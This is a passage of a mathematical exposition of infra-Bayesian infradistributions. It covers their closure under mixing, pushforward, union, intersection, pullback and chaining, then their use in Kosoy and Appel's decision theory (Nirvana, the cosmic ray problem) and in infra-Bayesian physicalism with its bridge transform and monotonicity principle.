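Mixing doesn't preserve sharpness. Certainty of outcome 0 and certainty of outcome 1 are both sharp, but their even mixture is a fair coin, which isn't. Mixing doesn't preserve the affine type either. An even mixture of complete ignorance about a coin and certainty of tails is crisp but not affine, because it allows exactly the probabilities of heads in [0, ½].

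An agent can mix infinitely many beliefs only if the weighted average of their Lipschitz constants is finite. This condition fails for the beliefs min(3ⁿf(0), f(1)) with weights 1/2ⁿ, where n = 1, 2, 3, …. Each belief contributes −(3/2)ⁿ to the value of the constant payoff −1, so the sum diverges to −∞.

### Merging outcomes and adding noise

A pushforward turns a belief about one quantity into a belief about another that depends on it. If a continuous function g turns each outcome x into g(x), the belief about g(x) is

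(g∗h)(f) = h(f∘g),

where f∘g is the payoff that gives f(g(x)) on outcome x. For example, an observer who knows only that a third of the balls in an urn are red, and who then stops distinguishing black from yellow, has an ordinary distribution that gives red probability ⅓.

A pushforward moves mass between outcomes without changing the total, and it leaves b unchanged, so the five types defined by λ and b survive. Sharpness survives too, because the lowest value of f(g(x)) over a compact set C is the lowest value of f over the image of C, which is also compact.

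An infradistribution can stop being affine when outcomes are merged. Suppose an observer knows only that black is exactly twice as likely as yellow. The credal set consists of the distributions (1 − 3t, 2t, t) on red, black and yellow, for t between 0 and ⅓. Merging red and black leaves the probabilities 1 − t and t, so the observer's equation is replaced by the inequality that yellow has a probability of at most ⅓, and the set is no longer affine.

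The new quantity can also depend on the old one by chance. A Markov kernel k assigns a probability distribution k(x) to each x, and the resulting belief values f at

(k∗h)(f) = h(x ↦ expected value of f under k(x)),

where "x ↦ …" means the payoff that gives the stated amount on outcome x. For example, an agent that is completely ignorant about which of the two worlds in the previous section it is in has the interval [0.1, 0.9] for the light. Ignorance about the worlds is sharp, but the belief about the light is only crisp. The other five types survive, since noise also moves mass without changing λ or b.

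### Union and intersection

If an agent has two candidate beliefs and no probabilities for which is right, it can take the union of their sets and add the mixtures of their members. The functional is

inf(h₁, h₂)(f) = the smaller of h₁(f) and h₂(f).

For urns A and B, the union is the interval [0.2, 0.9]. This is wider than the mixture [0.55, 0.75] because the agent no longer knows that a fair coin chooses the urn.

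Every dot of the union lies on or between dots of the two original beliefs, so the argument for mixtures also applies to unions. The union of the sharp beliefs on C₁ and C₂ is the sharp belief on C₁ ∪ C₂. The affine type does not survive unions, because the union of the single distributions 0.2 and 0.6 is the interval [0.2, 0.6], which is not a single distribution.

A union of infinitely many beliefs needs a common upper bound on their Lipschitz constants. It also needs, for every ε, one compact set of outcomes such that changing payoffs only outside it changes each belief's value by at most ε times the largest change in payoff. The beliefs min(nf(0), f(1)) for all n have no common Lipschitz bound, and their union would value the constant payoff −1 at minus infinity. Certainty of 0, certainty of 1, certainty of 2 and so on have no such common compact sets, and their union would be complete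 ignorance about a natural number, which isn't an infradistribution.

The intersection of two beliefs contains the a-measures that are in both sets. It combines two pieces of information, and it will later serve as the logical "and". Its functional is the lowest one that is at least as high as both h₁ and h₂:

sup(h₁, h₂)(f) = the highest value of p·h₁(f₁) + (1 − p)·h₂(f₂) for which p·f₁ + (1 − p)·f₂ ≤ f.

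The formula splits the payoff f into parts and evaluates each part using the belief that is most informative about it. Suppose one source says that exactly a third of the balls are red and another says that exactly a third are black. A bet pays 1 on red or black and 0 on yellow. Each statement alone guarantees an expected payoff of only ⅓, because the remaining balls could all be yellow. Taking p = ½, with f₁ paying 2 on red and f₂ paying 2 on black, gives ½ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅔ = ⅔. This is correct because the two statements together imply that a third of the balls are yellow.

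Suppose a measure λμ occurs in both sets, with lowest guaranteed payoffs b₁ and b₂. In the intersection, its guaranteed payoff must be at least the larger of these, so its minimal point is (λμ, max(b₁, b₂)). The mass is still λ, so the C-additive and 1-Lipschitz types survive intersection. The homogeneous type survives because b₁ and b₂ are both 0, which makes their maximum 0. The cohomogeneous type survives because both equal 1 − λ, and so does their maximum. The intersection of sharp beliefs on C₁ and C₂ is the sharp belief on the outcomes they share. The intersection of affine beliefs is affine, because combining two lists of linear equations gives another list of linear equations.

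Two beliefs may have no intersection. For example, the interval [0.2, 0.6] and the single probability 0.9 share no probability. An intersection can also contain a-measures but not be normalised. The homogeneous beliefs min(3f(0), f(1)) and min(f(0), 3f(1)) share only one minimal point, the measure with mass 0.75 on each outcome, so their intersection would assign a constant payoff of 1 the value 1.5. Two beliefs of the same named type have an intersection exactly when they share an ordinary probability distribution with b = 0. An infinite family has an intersection if every finite selection from it does.

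### Working backwards and combining unrelated beliefs

A pullback reverses a pushforward. Given a function g from X to Y and a belief h about Y, it returns the least informative belief about X that agrees with h:

g*(h)(f) = the highest value of h(f′) for which f′(g(x)) ≤ f(x) for every x.

With finitely many outcomes, the best f′ gives each y the lowest payoff among the outcomes x that lead to y. For example, pulling back the belief that red has probability ⅓ and "not red" has probability ⅔ to the three colours gives the affine belief "exactly a third are red". Payoffs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on red, black and yellow become 0.9 on red and 0.3 on "not red", so they are worth ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.5, the same as in the second section.

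Pulling a belief back and then pushing it forward returns the original belief, but pushing it forward first can lose information. Suppose an observer knows that red, black and yellow each have probability ⅓. After merging black and yellow and pulling the result back, the observer knows only the probability of red.

*LBIT Proofs 5* shows that the pullback consists of exactly the a-measures that the pushforward sends into the original set. Pushing forward doesn't change λ or b, so the minimal points of the pullback satisfy the same conditions as the original minimal points. The sharp belief on C pulls back to the sharp belief on all outcomes that lead into C. The affine type also survives, because a linear equation about Y becomes a linear equation about X.

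A pullback along g exists only if the belief about Y does not depend on payoffs at values that g never produces, and the outcomes that g sends into each compact set form a compact set. The second condition rules out the case where g sends every natural number to a single point, since certainty of that point would then pull back to complete ignorance about a natural number.

The free product combines a belief about X with a belief about Y when nothing is known about how the two are connected. It pulls both beliefs back to pairs (x, y) and takes the intersection. For two fair coins, the result contains every joint distribution in which each coin is fair, including one where they always land the same way and one where they never do. A bet that the coins match is therefore worth 0, although it would be worth ½ if they were independent. Pullback and intersection preserve the five types, sharpness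 and the affine type, so the free product does too.

The free product of two beliefs exists if each is homogeneous or 1-Lipschitz, even if they have different types, because each then contains an ordinary distribution with b = 0. Otherwise, it can fail to exist. For example, the coin-and-urn belief min(10/9·f(0), 5/9·f(1) + 4/9) has no free product with a fair coin. The coin-and-urn belief has b = 0 only at mass 10/9, and the fair coin has b = 0 only at mass 1. A joint measure has a single total mass, so it can't match both.

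### Chaining beliefs

When a situation unfolds in stages, an infrakernel K assigns to each starting point x an infradistribution K(x) over what comes next. K(x) must change continuously with x, and a single bound must hold for the Lipschitz constants of all the K(x). For all starting points in a compact set, the same compact sets of next outcomes must also account for nearly all of the value. If there are finitely many starting points, any assignment of infradistributions meets these conditions.

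The semidirect product of h and K is the belief about pairs (x, y) given by

(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ f(x, y))).

For each x, applying K(x) to the payoff as a function of y gives one number. Applying h to these numbers, as a function of x, gives the overall value of the payoff.

Suppose the probability p that x = 1 is in [0.2, 0.6]. If x = 0, the probability that y = 1 is in [0, 0.5], and if x = 1, it is exactly 0.9. A bet pays 1 if x and y are equal. When x = 0, the bet's value is 0.5, the lowest probability that y = 0. When x = 1, its value is 0.9. Under the chained belief, the bet's value is the minimum of 0.5(1 − p) + 0.9p over p in [0.2, 0.6], which is 0.58.

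The set description shows why chaining preserves the five types. Choose an a-measure (m, b) from the first belief, where m(x) is the mass it puts on x. For each x, choose an a-measure (λₓμₓ, bₓ) from K(x). The chained a-measure has total mass

Σ m(x)λₓ

and guaranteed payoff

b + Σ m(x)bₓ.

- If b and every bₓ are 0, the chained payoff is 0, so the homogeneous type survives.
- If every λₓ is 1, the total mass is Σ m(x), which is the mass of the first a-measure. When that is also 1, the chain is C-additive.
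- If every λₓ is at most 1, the total is at most Σ m(x), so the 1-Lipschitz type survives.
- In the cohomogeneous case, mass and payoff add up to b + Σ m(x)(λₓ + bₓ) = b + Σ m(x) = 1.

A crisp belief is homogeneous and C-additive, so the crisp type survives as well. For sharp beliefs, the chain's value is the lowest payoff over the pairs (x, y) with x in C and y in the compact set for x. *LBIT Proofs 3* proves that these pairs form a compact set.

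The affine type also survives chaining when there are finitely many outcomes. A constraint on the second stage, such as "if x = 1, then y = 1 has probability 0.9", can be rewritten as P(x = 1, y = 1) = 0.9·P(x = 1), which is linear in the joint distribution. These equations and those for the first stage together describe the whole chain.

Forgetting the first stage merges all pairs that have the same y, which can destroy the affine type. Mixing works this way. The first stage uses known probabilities to select one of the beliefs, the second stage draws an outcome from it, and the agent forgets which belief was selected. If the first-stage probabilities are uncertain, the result lies between a mixture and a union. For example, if the probability of using urn A is anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, the lowest probability of outcome 1 is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375, and the highest is 0.25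 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.825. Complete ignorance about which urn is used gives the union, [0.2, 0.9].

### Order and memory

When K(x) is the same for every x, the chain is called the direct product. Unlike the product of two ordinary distributions, it depends on the order. Suppose one coin is fair and the agent is completely ignorant about the other. A bet pays 1 if they match. If the unknown coin comes first, the fair coin matches it with probability ½ whatever it shows, so the bet is worth ½. If the fair coin comes first, the unknown coin may always land the opposite way, so the bet is worth 0. The order matters because the distribution at the second stage can depend on the result of the first, even though the set of possible distributions doesn't.

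This can make a chain too cautious. For example, a bet might pay 1 if two draws, with replacement, from the urn with between 30 and 45 red balls differ in colour. If the urn stays the same, the bet has an expected value of 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of red, and its worst case is 0.42, at p = 0.3. Chaining the interval [0.30, 0.45] with itself allows p to change between draws. The chance of a different colour is then at least 0.55 after red and at least 0.30 after black, so the chain's worst case is 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.375.

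In ordinary probability theory, every joint distribution splits into a distribution for the first stage and conditional distributions for the second. Infradistributions don't always split this way. For example, no chain describes the urn that stays the same. However, updating a chained belief gives another chained belief.

### The closure table

The table lists which types each operation preserves when all the beliefs involved have the same type. "Five types" refers to the homogeneous, cohomogeneous, C-additive, 1-Lipschitz and crisp types. The affine column assumes finitely many outcomes.

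| Operation | Five types | Sharp | Affine | Ordinary distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with known weights | yes | no | no | yes |
| Pushforward along a function | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Pushforward through a Markov kernel | yes | no | no | yes |
| Union | yes | yes | no | no |
| Intersection, if it exists | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pullback, if it exists | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Free product, if it exists | yes | yes | yes | no |
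| Chaining | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chaining, then forgetting the first stage | yes | yes | no | yes |

Two different ordinary distributions never have an intersection, so the "yes" for ordinary distributions in that row only covers a distribution intersected with itself.

### Why C-additivity matters in a chain

Even when composition preserves the type, it can change the value of bets on the first stage. Suppose a fair coin is followed by a second stage with the belief K(f) = min(3f(0), f(1)), whichever way the coin lands. A bet that pays 1 on heads and −1 on tails depends only on the coin, so it should be worth 0. But the chain first applies K to each payoff, which gives 1 for the constant 1 and −3 for the constant −1. The bet is therefore worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1.

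In general, a payoff that depends only on x is a constant by the time K(x) evaluates it. Projecting the chain back to its first stage gives

h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x))),

and this equals h(f) for every payoff and every h exactly when K(x)(c) = c for all x and all constants c. As the second section showed, that equation defines the C-additive type. If payoffs stay between 0 and 1, a 1-Lipschitz second stage is enough, because every 1-Lipschitz belief values the constants in that range correctly.

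The free product has the same weakness. If an agent combines the homogeneous belief min(3f(0), f(1)) with a fair coin about which it knows nothing else, the joint measures must have mass 1, because the coin's only mass is 1. The only measure of mass 1 in the homogeneous belief is certainty of outcome 1, so the agent becomes certain of outcome 1 even though the coin provides no information about it. When both beliefs are C-additive, projecting the free product returns each of them unchanged.

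Masses above 1 also accumulate. *LBIT Proofs 3* shows that the Lipschitz constant of a chain is at most the product of the constants of its stages. Chaining min(3f(0), f(1)) with itself reaches this bound. A guaranteed loss of 1 is valued at −3 after one stage, −9 after two and −59,049 after ten. If every stage is 1-Lipschitz, the chain is too, so losses can't grow in this way.

### Infinite chains

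An endless sequence of stages has no last stage to work backwards from, so Kosoy and Appel cut it off after n stages. They fill in the remaining stages with the worst outcomes from some fixed compact sets and use the finite chain to compute the payoff's value. The payoff's value under the belief about the whole sequence is the limit of these values as n grows.

Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability in [0.2, 0.6] that may differ from flip to flip, and heads on flip n pays 1/2ⁿ. The next table shows the value when the missing flips are all tails and when they are all heads.

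| Flips before the cutoff | Value with tails filled in | Value with heads filled in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.1998 | 0.2008 |

Both columns approach 0.2, so the choice of filler makes no difference. This depends on the payoff being continuous, which here means that distant flips matter less and less. A payoff of 1 if heads ever comes up isn't continuous, and if the probability of heads could be anywhere in [0, 0.6], filling in tails would give 0 at every cutoff and filling in heads would give 1.

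*LBIT Proofs 3* proves that the limit exists and doesn't depend on the filler, provided that every stage is C-additive. When stage n has infinitely many outcomes, the proof uses a compact set of them that leaves out at most ε/2ⁿ of the value, so the errors over all stages add up to at most ε. Projecting the infinite chain back to any finite number of stages returns the finite chain. The infinite chain is crisp if all its stages are crisp, and sharp if they are all sharp. Homogeneous and cohomogeneous stages add no further cases, since a C-additive stage of either type is crisp.

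A later appendix, *Proofs Theorem 1*, replaces C-additivity with weaker conditions, including that each stage must be 1-Lipschitz and must value every constant c at c or more. These conditions help with beliefs that are not normalised and with payoffs restricted to the range from 0 to 1. For a normalised belief on all bounded payoffs, they imply C-additivity. A positive constant c cannot be worth more than c because K is 1-Lipschitz and K(0) = 0. A negative c cannot be worth more than c because K is concave, K(0) = 0 and K(1) = 1. Since every constant must also be worth at least c, it is worth exactly c.

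Repeated chaining can also settle into a stable belief. Consider a system with states 0 and 1. From state 0, it moves to state 1 with a probability in [0.1, 0.3], and from state 1, it stays there with a probability in [0.5, 0.8]. If the current belief is that state 1 has a probability in [l, u], the next one is

[0.1 + 0.4l, 0.3 + 0.5u].

Starting from certainty of state 0, the interval becomes [0.1, 0.3], then [0.14, 0.45], then [0.156, 0.525], and it approaches [1/6, 0.6]. Any other crisp starting belief converges to the same limit. Kosoy and Appel prove that a unique stable crisp belief exists whenever distances between states are at most 1, K is crisp, and the distance between the credal sets K(x) and K(x′) is at most a fixed fraction of the distance between x and x′. Here that fraction is 0.5. The theorem also covers infinitely many states.

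### Limits

To say when one belief approaches another, Kosoy and Appel define the distance between two infradistributions as the largest value, over all bounded payoffs that change at a limited rate, of

|h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖).

Li(f) is the fastest rate at which f changes between outcomes, and ‖f‖ is its largest absolute value. This distance is always within a factor of 2 of the distance between the two sets of a-measures. If beliefs converge in this distance, the value of every payoff converges too. Equations define the homogeneous, cohomogeneous, C-additive and crisp types, and an inequality defines the 1-Lipschitz type. These conditions still hold in the limit, so limits of beliefs of each type keep that type. Limits of sharp beliefs are also sharp, because their sets C must converge to a compact set.

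A sequence of beliefs need not converge, however, or even have a convergent subsequence. On a compact space of outcomes, the crisp, sharp and cohomogeneous types each form a compact set, so every sequence within one of them has a subsequence that converges to a belief of the same type. λ and b are at most 1 in these types but have no such bound in the others.

- **Homogeneous beliefs** can have any mass of 1 or more. The beliefs min(nf(0), f(1)) value the constant −1 at −n, so no subsequence converges.
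- **C-additive beliefs** can have any guaranteed payoff, and since they are all 1-Lipschitz, the same example covers both types. Take min(f(0), f(1) + n). As n grows, the value of any fixed payoff approaches f(0), which would be certainty of outcome 0. But every set in the sequence still contains certainty of outcome 1, with b = n, and the supposed limit doesn't. The sets never get close to it, and the distance stays at 1 or more if the two outcomes are a distance of 1 apart.

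The second sequence causes no trouble if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, because all its beliefs then agree.

Affine beliefs can converge to a belief that isn't affine. Take the three-colour urn and the equation

p(yellow) = ε·(p(black) − p(red)).

For each ε > 0 this defines an affine belief. Since the probability of yellow can't be negative, black must be at least as likely as red. With ε = 0.1, the credal set is the segment from an even split between red and black to the distribution with probability 10/11 on black and 1/11 on yellow. As ε shrinks to 0, the second endpoint approaches certainty of black, so in the limit yellow is impossible and the probability of black can be anything from ½ to 1. This limit is crisp but not affine, because linear equations can't express "black is at least as likely as red".

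## Why did decision theory and physicalism turn to cohomogeneous beliefs?

An agent that updates on an observation may still care about the cases the observation ruled out, and g should then be the payoff it would have received in them. But once the agent has made a choice of its own, such as going left, it no longer cares what would have happened if it had chosen to go right. Appel drew this distinction in April 2021, in a post about hypotheses that describe the whole world, including the agent.

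In reinforcement learning, a hypothesis usually takes the agent's action as an input and returns a belief about what follows. A hypothesis about the whole world has no such input, because it also describes the agent's behaviour. To evaluate a policy (a complete rule for choosing actions), the agent can update on "I follow this policy" and look at the resulting value. The update requires a payoff for cases where the agent follows a different policy, and Appel sets it to 1, the best payoff.

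### The cosmic ray problem

Suppose an agent can go left for a payoff of 0.4 or right for a payoff of 0.5. A shower of cosmic rays might flip its action and corrupt its later decisions, in which case the payoff is 0. The agent assigns probability 0.999 to going left with no shower and 0.001 to a shower making it go right. By Bayes' rule, its expected payoff is 0.4 if it goes left and 0 if it goes right, because it believes it will go right only if a shower strikes. It therefore goes left, so its belief is self-fulfilling. Critics use this problem to argue against evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest conditional expected payoff.

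Appel uses the g = 1 update from the fourth section but leaves out the normalisation. The agent has to compare values across updates, one for each policy, and normalisation would put them on different scales. With a single distribution, normalisation would also bring back the values 0.4 and 0. Without it, going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006 and going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999, so the agent goes right, against its own prediction.

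Appel calls this behaviour diagonalization. It removes the self-fulfilling prophecy, but it would be dangerous in general, because an agent sure it wouldn't launch nuclear weapons would have a reason to launch them. Appel's remedy is a belief that doesn't assign a single probability to the agent's action. The table shows three ways of describing the cosmic ray problem.

| Distributions in the belief | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
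|---|---|---|---|
| One: left with no shower (0.999) or right with a shower (0.001) | 0.4006 | 0.999 | right |
| Two: certainly left with no shower; certainly right with a shower | min(0.4, 1) = 0.4 | min(1, 0) = 0 | left |
| Two: the agent intends left; the agent intends right; a shower flips either with probability 0.001 | min(0.4006, 0.999) = 0.4006 | min(0.999, 0.5005) = 0.5005 | right |

In the second description, going right causes the shower, so the agent should go left. In the third, showers are rare whatever the agent intends, so it should go right. Both beliefs contain a distribution in which the agent probably goes right. The payoff of 1 adds little to the expected value under that distribution, so that distribution determines the worst case for going right. Diagonalization determines the choice only when every distribution makes an action improbable.

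However, a distribution can affect a policy's value even if it makes the policy unlikely. Suppose that under one distribution the agent certainly follows a policy and receives 0.8, and under another it follows the policy with probability 0.3 and then receives 0.1. The second gives 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73, so the policy is worth 0.73, the lower of the two.

Setting g = 0 would make the update useless here. In the third description, the distribution in which the agent intends left would give going right a value of 0, and the other distribution would give going left a value of 0, so the two actions would tie.

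Appel also gives a reason for leaving one's own action so uncertain. An agent can look at any prediction of its action that follows from its beliefs, compute a little further, and do something else. Relative to those beliefs, the agent behaves like an adversary with more computing power, and Knightian uncertainty is the usual way to model such an adversary.

### Nirvana

Kosoy and Appel's 2020 decision theory already rewarded the agent for defying predictions. They added an imaginary state, Nirvana, which the agent enters whenever its action contradicts the hypothesis's prediction.

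Newcomb's problem shows how the device works. A reliable predictor puts a large prize, worth 0.9, in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a small prize, worth 0.1, beside it. The hypothesis leaves the prediction open, and an agent that proves the prediction wrong enters Nirvana, which is worth 1. Taking one box is therefore worth 0.9 if predicted and 1 otherwise, while taking both is worth 0.1 if predicted and 1 otherwise. The agent chooses the option with the better worst case, so it takes one box.

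The g = 1 update gives the same numbers without an imaginary state. The belief contains two distributions, one in which the predictor expects one box and the agent takes one, and one in which the predictor expects two and the agent takes two. Updating on "I take one box" leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into the a-measure with mass 0 and guaranteed payoff 1.

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that a-measure naturally represents a contradiction, the result of intersecting beliefs that have nothing in common. No possibilities remain that could lower the payoff, so the worst-case payoff is 1, the maximum. Appel proves that the g = 1 update is equivalent to leaving every outcome consistent with the policy unchanged and replacing every other outcome with a contradiction. On this account, what had looked like a trick follows from ordinary updating and worst-case reasoning.

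If payoffs have no upper limit, a contradiction is worth infinity. Updating on a policy then discards every distribution that gives any probability to another policy, and a policy becomes infinitely attractive if no distribution gives it probability 1. In the third description of the cosmic ray problem, both actions become infinitely attractive. Appel recommends the version with payoffs between 0 and 1, where the agent weighs defying a prediction against ordinary payoffs.

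As the fourth section showed, updating a crisp belief with g = 1 gives a cohomogeneous one, and further updates with g = 1 keep it cohomogeneous. Without normalisation, the dots still lie on the sloping line, and a contradiction is the point (0, 1) at the end of that line.

An agent could also keep its belief crisp by treating Nirvana as an ordinary outcome with reward 1. Appel shows that this translation is exact for hypotheses about sequences of actions and observations that don't include the policy. Under such hypotheses, the predictor can be wrong as long as the agent can expose the mistake. They cover Newcomb's problem, but not the variant in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly leaves that box empty, the agent never sees it full and can't prove the predictor wrong, so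 the hypothesis has to include the policy.

### From payoffs to losses

Kosoy and Appel's later work counts losses instead of payoffs. If 1 is the best payoff, the loss is ℓ = 1 − f. A minimal point of a cohomogeneous belief has b = 1 − λ, so it gives f the value

λμ(f) + b = λ(1 − μ(ℓ)) + 1 − λ = 1 − λμ(ℓ).

The guaranteed payoff has disappeared. The lowest value of f corresponds to the highest value of λμ(ℓ), so the worst-case loss is

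sup λμ(ℓ),

where "sup" is the least upper bound, the counterpart of inf. An agent that counts losses only needs a set of measures with mass at most 1. In Nirvana, the loss is 0, and so there is nothing to add up.

Kosoy and Appel call a measure of mass at most 1 a contribution. A homogeneous ultracontribution is a nonempty, closed, convex set of contributions that, for each of its members, also contains every contribution that puts no more mass on any outcome. Adding these smaller contributions doesn't change the worst case if losses aren't negative. If the set also contains a probability distribution, it is a cohomogeneous infradistribution in another notation.

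For example, the belief min(f(0), ½f(1) + ½) becomes

max(ℓ(0), ½ℓ(1)).

Its contributions put mass m₀ on outcome 0 and m₁ on outcome 1, with m₀ + 2m₁ ≤ 1. For the second section's payoff of 0.8 on outcome 0 and 0.2 on outcome 1, the worst-case loss is max(0.2, 0.4) = 0.4, so the value is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, as found there.

The word "homogeneous" now refers to doubling losses instead of payoffs, so a homogeneous ultracontribution corresponds to a cohomogeneous belief in the 2020 classification. The two uses are easy to confuse because the b term is missing in both.

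| Type in the 2020 classification | Value of a minimal point in payoffs | The same in losses | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohomogeneous | λμ(f) + 1 − λ | λμ(ℓ) | at most 1 |
| Homogeneous | λμ(f) | λμ(ℓ) + 1 − λ | at least 1 |
| Crisp | μ(f) | μ(ℓ) | exactly 1 |

The homogeneous belief min(3f(0), f(1)), for instance, becomes max(3ℓ(0) − 2, ℓ(1)), which is not a homogeneous ultracontribution. Only crisp beliefs are homogeneous in both senses.

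### What physicalism asks

Kosoy and Appel used this notation in late 2021 for infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that regard themselves as part of the physical world. They described the notation as a matter of convenience, and Appel had written most of the proofs in terms of payoffs before converting them.

Standard theories of learning agents start from the agent's own actions and observations. No observer has a special place in physics, so the agent must add "bridge rules" to any physical theory to specify where in the universe it is and how physical states become its observations. These rules are long and make true theories look complicated. They also distort which hypotheses seem simple. "If my camera goes completely black, the laws of physics change" is short when stated in terms of observations, but long when stated in terms of particles and fields, because the camera is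 a complicated object. An agent that favours simple hypotheses will therefore take this one too seriously.

A physicalist agent asks instead which computations the universe runs. If the universe runs the agent's own program on a certain history of observations, then a copy of the agent has that history. The agent's losses also depend on which computations run, so it doesn't need to express them in terms of any particular physical theory.

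A physicalist hypothesis is a belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a "computational universe" that assigns an output to every program and x is a physical state. Most computational universes are mathematically wrong. For example, one might assign the output 42 to a program that computes 7 × 9. The wrong ones are included because no agent can work out every program's output in advance.

### The bridge transform

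The bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and adds a third component α, the set of computational universes that the physical state leaves open. The universe runs a program if every member of α gives that program the same output, since the physical state then determines the output.

A contribution over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transformed belief if it passes two tests. First, y must always be a member of α. Second, for every function from computational universes to computational universes, if we apply it to y and delete the mass wherever the new y falls outside α, the original hypothesis must allow what remains when α is ignored. The idea is that one may freely change any computational fact that the physical world doesn't record.

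Consider one program with output 0 or 1 and a lamp that is on or off. The agent is completely ignorant about the output.

- **The lamp is on exactly when the output is 1.** Suppose the output is 1, the lamp is on and α = {0, 1}. Changing the output to 0 while the lamp stays on gives a pair that the hypothesis rules out, so the triple fails. With α = {1}, the same change deletes the mass, and the triple passes. The universe certainly runs the program.
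- **The lamp is on whatever the output is.** Now α = {0, 1} passes, because the hypothesis allows both outputs with the lamp on. The universe may not be running the program.
- **The lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.4 if it is 0.** The two cases share a probability of 0.4 for "on" and 0.1 for "off". The highest probability that the program isn't running is therefore 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

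Kosoy and Appel prove in general that, for a program with two outputs, the highest probability that it isn't running is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two physical distributions. Here that distance is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

### Why the mass must be able to fall below 1

The second test deletes mass, so it needs beliefs that contain measures of mass below 1. In the third lamp example, when the output is 1, the contribution puts 0.5 on α = {0, 1} and 0.5 on α = {1}. Changing the output to 0 deletes the second half, leaving a measure of mass 0.5. An ultracontribution allows this measure because it contains every measure smaller than one of its members.

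A credal set contains only measures of mass exactly 1. If the original hypothesis were a strict credal set, any change that deleted mass would fail the test, and only sets α that contain every computational universe could pass. The transform would then never describe a universe that runs a program, and in the first lamp example nothing would pass.

The agent's choice of policy needs smaller measures for the same reason. To evaluate a policy, a physicalist agent intersects the transformed belief with the cases in which its program does what the policy prescribes, then takes the worst-case loss. An ultracontribution contains the part of each member that lies in those cases, so the intersection deletes the rest of the mass. This is the g = 1 update written in terms of losses. In the third description of the cosmic ray problem, going left has a worst-case loss of max(0.999 × 0.6, 0.001 × 1) =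 0.5994, and going right has one of max(0.001 × 1, 0.999 × 0.5) = 0.4995. Subtracting these from 1 gives the earlier values, 0.4006 and 0.5005. If the belief were a credal set, the intersection would be empty for both actions, since neither distribution gives either action probability 1.

The policy has to match the program's behaviour only on histories in which the universe actually ran all the agent's earlier decisions. Kosoy and Appel don't hold the agent responsible for copies with false memories, because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn.

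### Why ordinary probabilities don't work

A reader asked whether the same theory was possible with ordinary probability distributions. Kosoy answered that it wasn't, because the bridge transform would then imply, more or less, that the universe runs every program all the time.

Suppose a program has 1,000 possible outputs, and the agent gives each a probability of 0.001, whatever the physical state. Consider the case in which α contains all 1,000 outputs, meaning that the physical world holds no information about the output. If we replace every output with the first one, all the mass in this case lies on the first output, and the hypothesis allows that output a mass of only 0.001. So the agent can give this case a probability of at most 0.001, even though such a universe intuitively shows no sign of running the program. If the agent instead has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output,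 the limit is 1. As Kosoy put it, one needs Knightian uncertainty about a program's result to ask meaningfully whether the universe runs it.

Policies degenerate as well, because a single distribution over the agent's behaviour makes most of them improbable. Those policies therefore lead to Nirvana, as going right did in the first description of the cosmic ray problem.

Older theories assume a sharp boundary between agent and environment. In that setting, Kosoy and Appel prove that the physicalist agent's losses agree with the usual ones, provided that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. The losses no longer agree when a predictor simulates the agent. A selfish physicalist agent counts the simulation as a real copy of itself, so it can incur losses from a situation that occurs only in the simulation.

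### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but not that it isn't. In the lamp examples, α = {1} always passes when the output is 1, even if the lamp has nothing to do with the program. If a triple passes, so does any triple with the same y and x and a smaller α that still contains y. Kosoy and Appel justify this by arguing that a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on further computations.

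This restricts what an agent can care about. Suppose a world in which nothing runs has a loss of 0.5, and a world with a suffering mind has a loss of 0.9. The belief always leaves open that the suffering mind is running, so the worst-case loss is 0.9 in both worlds, and the agent has no reason to prevent the suffering. A loss has its intended effect only if it never rises when more computations run, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Under this principle, destroying everything is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself never do harm.

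A reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy and Appel had raised the same problem in the original post. They suggested that people may not be perfect physicalists, or that the theory may be wrong. They also suggested that an agent may never be certain that death is final, so that a preference for death reflects a hope about what follows, or that one should perhaps accept the principle's strange consequences. In a review about a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every known solution required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". Kosoy still considered physicalism the best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains it.

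A later post, for which Kosoy devised the mathematics, removes the principle. Its "conservative" bridge transform starts from the maximal contributions, those in which α can't be enlarged. Under these, the universe runs no more computation than the hypothesis requires. If the lamp is on whatever the program outputs, the transform implies that the program isn't running. An agent can then assign a higher loss to a world with more computation, and a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by the copy that is best off.

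The original post had considered a similar repair and rejected it. With the first transform, learning more about the world can only remove possibilities, and Kosoy and Appel expected that losing this property would harm learning. The conservative transform lacks it. For example, if there is one physical state and two computational universes, 1 and 2, an agent that knows nothing about which universe is correct concludes that physics and computation have no connection, so α = {1, 2}. If it then learns that 1 is correct, it concludes that α = {1}, a possibility it had excluded before. Nobody has yet determined how much this matters, because physicalist agents have no learning theory. The later post calls this absence the largest gap in the theory and proposes to start by defining a physicalist version of regret. Both transforms work on ultracontributions, so the choice between them doesn't affect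 the type of belief.

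## Which type can give meaning to logical statements?

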